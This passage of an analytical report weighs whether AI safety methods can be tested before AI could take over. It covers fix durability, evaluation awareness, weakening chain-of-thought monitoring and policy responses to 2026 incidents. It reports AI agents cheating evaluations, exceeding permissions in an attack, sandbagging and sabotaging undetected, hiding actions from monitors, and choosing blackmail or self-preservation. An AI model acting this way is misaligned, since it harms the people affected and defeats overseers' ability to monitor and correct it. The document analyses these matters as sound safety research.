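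This is the closest anyone has come to running the frozen test, and the result favours the critics. But a larger model is not the same as a later generation. The small models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the largest of the others had no more than about 33 billion. The researchers also did not check whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on other tasks. Companies rely heavily on this kind of training to make models more capable, so a fix that it erased would be of little use.

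In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The best set raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 searched from scratch instead of reusing an old method, so the experiment did not test frozen fixes. It does support Marks's and Greenblatt's hope that weaker AIs can do useful alignment work on stronger ones.

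It is less clear how far that hope extends. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the gap is around seven weeks of progress. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score. They note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

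### Can models tell when they are being tested?

If models get better at recognising tests as they get more capable, safety results will become less reliable just as people need them more. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that larger models were better at detecting evaluations, and that this ability grew predictably with size, following a power law.

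The pattern did not hold up in a later study. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined 11 models from three families. In two of the families, the signal did not grow steadily with size and was sometimes weaker in larger models. The internal signal also did not reliably match the model's behavior.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of each of six open-weight models to predict whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models therefore carry some information about whether they are in a test. However, the probe may partly be detecting the style of the prompts, and the result doesn't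 show that the models use this information to decide how to behave.

These studies support the first half of the trustee argument, that an AI may notice the difference between a test and a real situation. They used models well behind the frontier and do not show that the problem grows predictably with scale. They also do not address the second half, that an AI may work out that it is too weak to win. A probe that detects tests would not reveal whether a model has worked this out.

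### Better behaviour, harder to check

The move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a real change of generation, and OpenAI published results for both models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Forkast, a trade news site, gives figures for how well each model can control what it writes in its chain of thought.

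| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% (without production safeguards) | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in coding tasks | | About half as many as Sol |
| Control over its own chain of thought | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first two rows favour Barak. After OpenAI's agents misbehaved in July, the company studied what had happened, and its next flagship model did much better on a test of the same fault, as we would expect if developers can learn from survivable failures. However, OpenAI wrote the test after it knew what the fault looked like. The lesson also may not have lasted, since OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when that model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

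The third row supports Yudkowsky's position, because a model that can control its chain of thought can keep incriminating remarks out of it. OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include such remarks in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Forkast reports that under such instructions, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of cases.

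How worrying this is depends partly on the instructions Astra was given. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes OpenAI's distinction between adversarial tests, which push the model to evade its monitors, and tests that leave its behaviour alone. Monitorability fell in both, but the most alarming results come from the adversarial tests, which show what Astra can do when asked and give little sign that it would choose to. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and thinks the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Those may still include fairly long tasks, given the earlier estimate that Astra can solve problems of 15 to 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning.

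OpenAI says that recurrent depth had little or nothing to do with why monitoring got harder, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary whose writer doubts this. If OpenAI is right, a safety method weakened between generations for reasons that OpenAI's researchers are still investigating. The Stack quotes one of them, Tomek Korbak, who is "deeply worried" by the trend and says that chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute.

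Smaller models have shown a hint of this pattern. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked two small models through reinforcement learning. Their reasoning quickly became easier to monitor in the first 300 steps, then the gains stalled or slightly reversed. A developer who looked only at those steps would have predicted steady improvement.

OpenAI measured the decline before releasing Astra, which supports Barak's view that researchers will see their methods failing. But Astra's better behaviour is reassuring only if the tests would have caught bad behaviour, and one of the main tools for catching it has become less reliable.

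### From one generation to the threshold

Even an excellent record from one generation to the next would not show that a method works past the threshold. Suppose researchers ran the frozen test on ten successive pairs of models, and almost all of the effect survived each time. None of those models could have taken over the world, so they all had the same reason to behave. Even if each model was more capable than the last, the researchers still would not know how a model would behave once it could take over.

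Barak's best answer to this is that a real thief might not wait for the billion. He thinks the argument for a sudden betrayal assumes that an AI cares only about total victory. An AI that also wanted smaller things would have many chances to take them, and people would catch some of its attempts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score are a good example, since waiting would have served them better.

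Those agents are evidence that today's models are not patient schemers. But companies respond to such incidents by training their next models not to repeat them. That training could remove a model's goal of stealing, or it could teach the model when stealing won't further its goals. Kokotajlo made a similar point to Barak, that models may keep improving on every kind of misalignment researchers can test for while getting worse on the kinds they can't. Below Greenblatt's level X, researchers can still tell an honest model from a patient schemer by catching the schemer in a mistake. Above X, they would need a method that doesn't depend on the model making a mistake, such as a reliable way to read its goals from its internal activity.

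## Will warnings come, and will anyone act on them?

Developers who can't tell an honest model from a patient schemer could still avoid the critical try by not building the next model. They would need a reason to stop, and a frightening failure by a weaker AI might provide one. People who work on AI policy call such an event a warning shot. For one to help, three things have to happen:

- An AI fails visibly before the threshold.
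- People treat the failure as evidence about stronger systems, and not just as one company's mistake.
- They respond strongly enough, and soon enough, to prevent the critical try or improve its odds.

The warning claim is true if any of the three fails to happen, so its critics have to show all of them.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 because of what its agents had done in July, so the claim that nobody will ever heed a warning is false. The version worth testing is that the responses will be too small or too late. How large they must be depends on how much work remains. For example, a two-week pause achieves very little if researchers are two years short of a working alignment method.

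### What MIRI's writers say about warnings

In early 2021, Soares advised people in effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the work on AI risk, to do everything they could to get governments to handle biological risk sensibly. He thought this would be practice for AI. His test was gain-of-function research, which includes making viruses more dangerous to study them. If campaigners could not get the world to ban it after a pandemic, he argued, they would not get countries to coordinate on AI. Only a few researchers wanted to do the experiments, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.

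In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) reported that campaigners had been able to do "approximately nothing". He had some sympathy for the reply that their advisers were still too junior and might be influential by the next crisis. But he thought anyone relying on this had to explain why sensible voices would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answered "Maybe" to the title question of *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They doubt that a warning will be clear. In their account, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence tries to escape now and then in a contrived laboratory test, rather than destroying a tenth of the planet, and people shrug it off. The next attempt is slightly more competent, but it is no longer news. They call this the Lemoine effect,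 after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from a disaster, because an AI that fails clumsily enough to be stopped will be much weaker than a superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they had to hurry and build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

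However, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians who were ready could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States similarly overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials had already wanted to and now had an excuse.

MIRI is trying to prepare governments to act on warnings. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of Congress had asked what legislation would help. MIRI is therefore best read as claiming that warnings will probably be wasted if people have not prepared for them.

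### Will people see failures in time?

Barak thinks warnings will come. In the discussion under his review of the book, he said that if AI is on course to cause extinction, he expects the harm it does to grow exponentially beforehand, much as its capabilities have. He doesn't expect alignment to succeed by default, but he expects any failure to come as a series, with each one worse than the last.

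One opponent replied that an AI planning to take over would not reveal its plans by committing smaller crimes first, because doing so would be obviously stupid. The opponent agreed that current models do stupid things of this kind, but said they were not the models to worry about. Another commenter thought that current safety methods make disasters less likely but not smaller. In that case, the first bad failure could be very large.

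Barak gave no growth rate, but we can illustrate his forecast with numbers. Suppose the worst accident with a misaligned AI so far had killed one person, and the worst toll then rose tenfold a year, about as fast as METR's time horizons have been growing. The toll would take ten years to reach everyone alive. An accident that killed 10,000 people would come about six years before that, which would be ample warning.

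Suppose instead that AI could take over in three years. For the death toll to rise exponentially from one to eight billion in that time, it would have to grow 2,000-fold a year, reaching 2,000 in the first year and four million in the second. So anyone who expects both a takeover within a few years and a smooth rise in harm should expect enormous disasters very soon. If they don't come, the comforting part of Barak's forecast will have failed, although people would also see a quiet period if AI were safe.

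The incidents of 2026 support him on a smaller point. They came to light when no AI seemed close to being able to take over, so visible failures can come before that threshold. But forecasters have disagreed about whether any will be large enough to frighten people, partly because they mean different things by "warning shot".

In comments on Soares's post, Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning below 10%, while Eli Lifland put it at 75% and would count events that gave a rather inaccurate picture of the danger. A MIRI writer gave 12% for an event at least a tenth as deadly and shocking as the September 11 attacks. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably count for Lifland, but it falls far short of the MIRI writer's definition because it killed nobody.

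### A checklist for warnings

David Abecassis, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, has published a framework for predicting whether a warning will lead to effective action. He grades types of event as pass, fail or uncertain on each criterion. He left AI systems that go out of control for later work, but the criteria are easy to apply to the July attack. The last column gives this report's own judgements.

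| Criterion | Meaning | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event will plausibly happen | It happened |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Probably, since no AI seems able to take over yet |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak, because nobody was hurt and daily life went on |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Partly, because the attack took three days but the facts came out over weeks |
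| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds have to change | Mixed, because researchers had seen similar behaviour in tests |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Strong, because OpenAI identified its own agents |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed, because the victim also needed AI to investigate |
| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready | Partly, because legislators had a bill within days, though a narrow one |

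Abecassis's own examples show how a terrible event can still fail as a warning. If AI helped start a pandemic, investigators might never prove it. Scientists still don't know where COVID-19 came from, and a careful attacker could split the work among several accounts and models. Doctors would also be using AI to fight the disease, which would make people want more of it.

Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but their effect on the public has little to do with how sophisticated they are. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, although the criminals never touched its controls, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. Hackers had carried out a much more sophisticated attack in 2015, when they cut off electricity in Ukraine, but hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it.

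The framework is a useful checklist, but it doesn't yet make predictions. Abecassis gives no weights, so it's unclear what to expect from an event that passes five criteria and fails three. The last column of the table was also filled in with hindsight. A fairer test would be to have several people grade the next serious incident within a week, before anyone knows how governments will respond, and then compare their grades with the response.

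### What did people conclude from the failures?

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets two conditions for a good warning. The AI must show impressive technical ability, and it must be clearly misaligned. The July agents met the first condition. The second is easier to dispute. OpenAI had told the agents to attack practice systems and had left off its usual safeguards, so anyone who wants to can see the attack as a badly run test.

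Congress's first response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the July attack. The act would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

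Later proposals deal more directly with stronger systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to keep overseeing AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to address the pace of progress directly. These rules go well beyond what fixing a badly configured test would require.

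It is harder to know what the public has concluded. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But voters angry about electricity bills would also have given that answer, and a law that makes data centres pay for their own power would not address superintelligence.

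President Trump has drawn a milder conclusion. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying in November that AI is "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.) He also said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it.

### A scale for responses

It is easy to call any response large or small after the fact, so it helps to fix a scale first:

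1. *Statement.* Someone acknowledges the danger, opens talks or proposes a rule.
2. *Internal fix.* A developer repairs its own systems and carries on.
3. *Temporary pause.* A developer stops some of its work and resumes when it is satisfied.
4. *Lasting restraint.* A developer gives up something valuable indefinitely, or accepts conditions that outsiders can check and that it cannot easily drop.
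5. *Binding law.* A government imposes duties that developers cannot lawfully ignore.
6. *International limit.* The leading AI countries restrict development and verify that the others comply.

A bill or promise counts as a statement until it takes effect. The scale ranks responses by how hard they are for one company to reverse, so a higher step is not always more useful. A long pause could do more good than a law that only requires companies to publish safety plans.

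### How far did the responses of 2026 get?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published one of many statements, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. It called for coordination across the industry and between countries. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match this. If the evaluators have real access and the companies cannot send them away at will, the promise could become a lasting restraint.

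On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. By January, people should know whether the companies have kept this part of the accord.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks were due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which mention exchanging views but set no limits on anyone. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping reportedly agreed that people must always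 take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. The reporting channel could be valuable in an emergency, but these agreements are still only a first step.

The companies did more. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and according to *Path to Astra* it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

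OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and stopped testing or running them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

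The companies gave something up to make these pauses, which are evidence against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible. But the pauses were short. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, two weeks is about an eighth of the doubling time. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to go on.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI cancelled a release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. This may be more than a pause. If OpenAI never releases the model, the restraint would be lasting but modest, because a developer can train and use a dangerous model without selling it.

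Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction earlier in the year. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change came before the summer's incidents, and it shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that only it enforces. Anthropic still paused some of its work six months later.

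Some states already have binding laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the legislature passed it in 2025, so the incidents of 2026 cannot have caused it. The Associated Press reports that by early December Congress had not agreed on what a federal law should include. Three serious bills were circulating, and all of them would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

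Their main criticism of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take 18 months to come into force. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, and it may matter more than the rest of the bill.

By December 2026, companies had clearly reached the third step and perhaps the fourth, while the federal government was still on the first. This fits what some of Soares's critics expected in 2022. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had always hoped that warnings would change the behaviour of companies already sensitive to the risk, and had not relied on governments to act.

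Larsen went further in the same thread, putting the chance at 80% that after a warning shot people would devote more resources to alignment and be more cautious about capabilities. He also expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment. Habryka offered to bet against him. The pauses fit Larsen's general forecast, but they fall far short of the shift he expected at OpenAI.

The two forecasters were even further apart on whether a response would be enough. Given a warning, Larsen's estimates imply a 56% chance that people respond and that the response is sufficient (80% × 70%). Lifland gave a 50% chance that the AI safety community would have a good plan, 35% that it would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn a doomed future into a good one, which together come to about 0.9%. Lifland considered only otherwise doomed worlds, so the figures aren't strictly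 comparable, but that can hardly explain all of the difference. Most of it comes from the last step, where Larsen is far more hopeful that extra time and effort would solve alignment, and nothing governments did in 2026 could settle whether they would.

### How long did another dangerous field take?

Gain-of-function research is a good comparison because Soares chose it as a test before anyone knew how it would turn out. The argument over this research began in earnest in 2011, when two groups of scientists made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The US government paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017. After COVID-19 emerged, some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and the question is still unresolved.

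Soares was right in 2022 that the pandemic had changed very little, but action came later. In *Caring, the problem within*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the research, writes that it took 13 years to get action on the most dangerous experiments, and that it came from an unexpected source, an executive order by President Trump. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed.

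On the scale above, the field went from a temporary pause to binding rules in one country, and never reached an international limit. The 13-year delay is discouraging for AI, because most people in this debate expect the critical try much sooner than that. The rules also took a sympathetic president, which campaigners could not have planned.

The response also had side effects. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports scientists' complaints that changing policies had delayed or discouraged low-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses, and that the review system was slow and opaque. A response to AI could similarly burden harmless products without restricting the most dangerous training runs.

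One case proves little, as Kokotajlo told Soares at the time, because governments can be bad at one problem and good at a harder one. As counterexamples, commenters offered the Y2K computer bug, the programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Another commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that it is easy to ban things nobody really wants, such as human cloning or chemical weapons. Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, so non-proliferation is a more hopeful precedent than those bans, although it didn't require governments to give up something that makes money, as AI does.

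AI may also need a larger response than most precedents did. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA needed only an internal fix. It traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, redesigned the spacecraft and reached the Moon two years later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that AI companies can't do the same, because they don't understand their models well enough to trace bad behaviour to its cause, and instead retrain a model until the behaviour becomes rare. If that is right, the first two steps of the scale will not be enough, and a warning will help only if it makes people stop.

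### What to watch for

The next Congress sits until January 2029, which gives a natural deadline for a test. Both sides could sign up to something like this:

| By the end of 2028 | For the warning claim | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | They still last weeks, and the company alone decides when to resume | A company stays stopped until outsiders have verified its fixes |
| US law | Congress passes nothing, or only duties to publish and report | A regulator delays or blocks a model that its developer wanted to train or release |
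| Repeated incidents | Similar failures draw weaker responses each time | Responses grow even when the harm does not |
| United States and China | They exchange views | They agree on a limit and inspect each other's compliance |

A law could pass for reasons that have little to do with rogue agents. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of Iraq also involved a pretext. For the no-retries thesis, the motive matters less than whether the law can slow or stop a dangerous training run.

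Results in the left-hand column would also need careful reading if nothing alarming happened in the meantime. It would be strong evidence for the claim if governments ignored a dozen serious incidents, but much weaker evidence if they did nothing in two quiet years.

Repeated incidents will probably give the earliest results, and two escapes by OpenAI's agents have already given a small one. If the Lemoine effect were strong, OpenAI should have cared less about the second escape than about the first. The second, in September, did far less damage than the first, the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI stopped a wider range of work because of it. However, the company was by then facing a Senate investigation and had the whole industry's attention, so its response to an incident after that attention has moved on will be a better test.

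## What no test on weaker systems can settle

By the end of 2028, people should know much more about how governments respond to AI incidents. Developers could learn just as much about detection and about how long their fixes last, if they planted misbehaviour in their own systems and reapplied old fixes to new models. Some questions would still be open, and they fall into three classes:

- *True by definition.* No experiment is needed. For example, nobody gets a second go at a critical try, and an unaligned AI at Yudkowsky's "dangerous" level is fatal by definition.
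- *Testable but untested.* An experiment on systems that exist, or soon will, would count for or against the claim, but nobody has run it.
- *Untestable in principle.* No observation of pre-threshold systems could directly confirm or refute the claim.

| Question | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can people stop an AI that has a decisive strategic advantage? | True by definition | If they could, it wouldn't have one |
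| Does a safety fix survive several generations of models? | Testable but untested | Developers have the old fixes and the new models |
| Do models work out that they are too weak to win, and behave well for that reason? | Testable but untested | Researchers can look for it in the models' reasoning and internal activity |
| Will an AI that could take over try to? | Untestable in principle | No pre-threshold AI could take over |
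| Could people recover from a takeover? | Untestable in principle | No pre-threshold AI can carry one out |

Both sides sometimes misjudge which questions can be tested. A proponent who says that experiments on today's models have no bearing on alignment is treating untested questions as untestable. A critic who says that developers will simply test a superintelligence before they trust it is assuming that testing can answer a question it can't.

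In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps cannot settle the last two. People will learn the answer to the third by living through it. The second needs to be split, because researchers can measure how hard it is to align the next model, but not how hard it is to align the first model that could defeat humanity.

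### An AI that could win

The most important untestable question is how a system behaves once it could succeed at a takeover. Researchers have thought of several ways to study it indirectly.

Researchers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it can take over, and train it not to. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that this only works on an AI weak enough to fool, and that telling an AI it has a weapon is different from letting it build one and understand it in detail. These are good reasons to distrust a result in which the AI behaves well. If the AI grabbed the fake weapon, the result would be much more informative, because it would show what the AI wanted.

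Researchers with a good enough theory of how artificial minds work could also predict what state an AI would be in if it had a real chance to betray them, then recreate that state safely in a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whether the laboratory state matches the real one depends on the theory, which nobody will have tested on an AI that has such a chance. The AI may also change a great deal internally as it becomes superintelligent, and it may build successors that work differently.

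This does replace one untested claim with another, but not all untested claims are equally doubtful. Nobody yet has a theory that has correctly predicted how dozens of models would change as they became more capable, but such a theory would deserve far more trust than one that researchers had adjusted after each surprise.

Physics suggests another approach, which is to test extreme conditions on something too small to hurt anyone. In the early 1900s, physicists measured electrons moving at a large fraction of the speed of light and found that Newton's laws did not fit. They found the limits of Newtonian mechanics this way, without needing Soares's near-light-speed spacecraft.

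Researchers could similarly let an AI win something real but limited, such as complete control of a small company's network. But unlike an electron, an AI may behave differently when it knows someone can stop it. It may know that people outside the network can still switch it off, just as Soares's mock dictator knows that the townspeople can take his job away.

### The charge that the thesis is unfalsifiable

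If the central question is untestable, critics can fairly ask why anyone should believe the pessimistic answer. Barnett and colleagues want the theory behind the prediction to have some support from systems that exist. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But if the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable."

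Barnett and colleagues object particularly to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly. They reply that one could doubt anyone's good behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but they consider the second idea implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

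The philosopher Karl Popper made this kind of complaint famous. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he proposed that a theory is empirical science only if it rules out some possible observation. He later gave the example of Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Such feelings could lead one man to drown a child to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and another to die trying to save the child to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that the theory would fail to explain. Barnett and colleagues similarly suspect that any behaviour by an AI would fit the theory in the book.

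Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present behaviour, however. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's supplement, they say that a truly helpful AI and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary use, so people should look at unusual cases. They list six:

- Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail, schemed and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
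- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, xAI's chatbot, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They argue that these cases fit their theory of "alien drives" and don't fit the view that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and looks human, since people also cheat, flatter and blackmail.

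The list shows that the theory bears on current systems, so the charge is too strong as worded. Calling the behaviour human is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster too, as one reader of the essay pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum. But a commenter on LessWrong made a better objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not have changed their minds if none of the six cases had happened. If so, the cases illustrate their belief but are not the reason for it.

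### Do logical arguments count as evidence?

Other readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the demand for data was misplaced. One argued that some dangerous behaviours will not appear, or will be trivial to counter, until AI is very capable. This reader reasoned that if a person can already think of a way to deceive an AI's trainers, a superhuman AI could think of one too, even if current models can't. The reader called it "silly" to answer a logical argument by saying that it has no empirical evidence.

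A valid argument lets people reach conclusions about things they have never seen, but those conclusions are only as well supported as the premises. The premises here include factual claims about AI that researchers can test on current models, for example that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, or that training it to be nice gives it only a rough imitation of niceness. So the reply is correct, but proponents who make it have more to test.

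Yudkowsky has also argued that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. Commenters on LessWrong gave some fair examples. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. A weak chess player facing the program Stockfish can't predict its next move but can be sure that it will win.

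A critic replied that people who really know how a process ends can usually say something about the middle. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, even without knowing its colour. The same is true of the atom, since physicists can predict that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute. Proponents therefore don't need a timetable for AI, but if they are very confident about the ending, they should be able to make some distinctive predictions about what comes before it.

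### Cookies and Ponzi schemes

Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of the charge in 2024, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, with a story about a fraud. In the story, everyone who has withdrawn money from Bernie Bankman's fund has received 144% of their investment after two years. Bankman's spokesman says that only an elaborate theory about Bankman's hidden motives could lead anyone to expect a different result next time. He also calls the theory unfalsifiable, because a sceptic won't say whether the fund will collapse within two years.

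Yudkowsky replies that "honest" and "scheming" are both theories about something nobody has observed. The past payments fit both, since a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money) also pays at first. He also denies that a claim is better just because it is easier to refute. A single toss of a coin found on the street can refute the theory that it always lands heads but not the theory that it is fair, yet this is no reason to believe that it always lands heads.

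Bankman's payments and the coworker's cookies both look like good behaviour, but each could have an innocent explanation or a sinister one. We trust the coworker because poisoners are extremely rare, and we distrust Bankman because funds that honestly return 20% every year are extremely rare. We can't learn from either story how common hostile aims are among very capable AIs, which is the point in dispute. When critics call the danger implausible and proponents disagree, they are disagreeing about how likely it seemed from the start.

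Later in the essay, Yudkowsky applies the story to AI and sketches five stages. In the first, today's models are too simple to have dangerous thoughts behind their behaviour. In the second, models talk openly about stupid plans, and companies train them to stop. In the third, models have more coherent goals, which companies can still partly train away. In the fourth, models know what people want to see and show it to them. In the fifth, they calculate that they will win, and act.

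The theory predicts that models will visibly misbehave in the early stages and that companies will then train the misbehaviour away, so it is more than an all-purpose excuse. But from the fourth stage until the end, Yudkowsky and an optimist both expect good behaviour. The theory therefore stops making distinctive predictions about behaviour just when people would most like to check it. It could still make predictions about what researchers will find inside the models.

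### The optimists' claim is untestable too

An optimist who says safety methods will keep working past the threshold is also making a claim about systems nobody can test yet. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about plans for several superintelligences to police one another.

One LessWrong commenter concluded that unfalsifiability is symmetric. If two theories make the same predictions up to the threshold, no earlier observation can favour either, so neither side can fairly hold this against the other. A second commenter disagreed, arguing that if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute everyone who said he never would, but if he didn't, that wouldn't refute those who believe he will return someday.

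Popper described this asymmetry. No number of black ravens can refute the claim that there is a white one somewhere. "At some level of capability, AI gains a decisive strategic advantage" has the same form, because a proponent can always say that the level is higher than today's. Barak complained about appeals to an unknown future breakthrough, which also have this form. Both claims become easier to test if their proponents say roughly when the event will happen and what people should see before it.

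The claim that safety methods will always hold is easier to refute in theory than the pessimistic claim, since a single takeover would refute it. But a takeover might leave nobody to record the result. If people lived for decades alongside AIs that could have taken over and didn't, that would be strong evidence against the pessimistic claim, but they could only get this evidence by risking a takeover.

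A claim that is hard to check may still be true, but people should be suspicious of anyone who is almost certain of it. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI, and calls this confidence premature. On the other side, one reader in the forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay put the chance of any single being dominating all others within ten years below 0.001%, though he said this was just a guess.

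### Every test checks several things at once

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own. A physicist also has to assume that the instruments work and that other theories are correct. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which.

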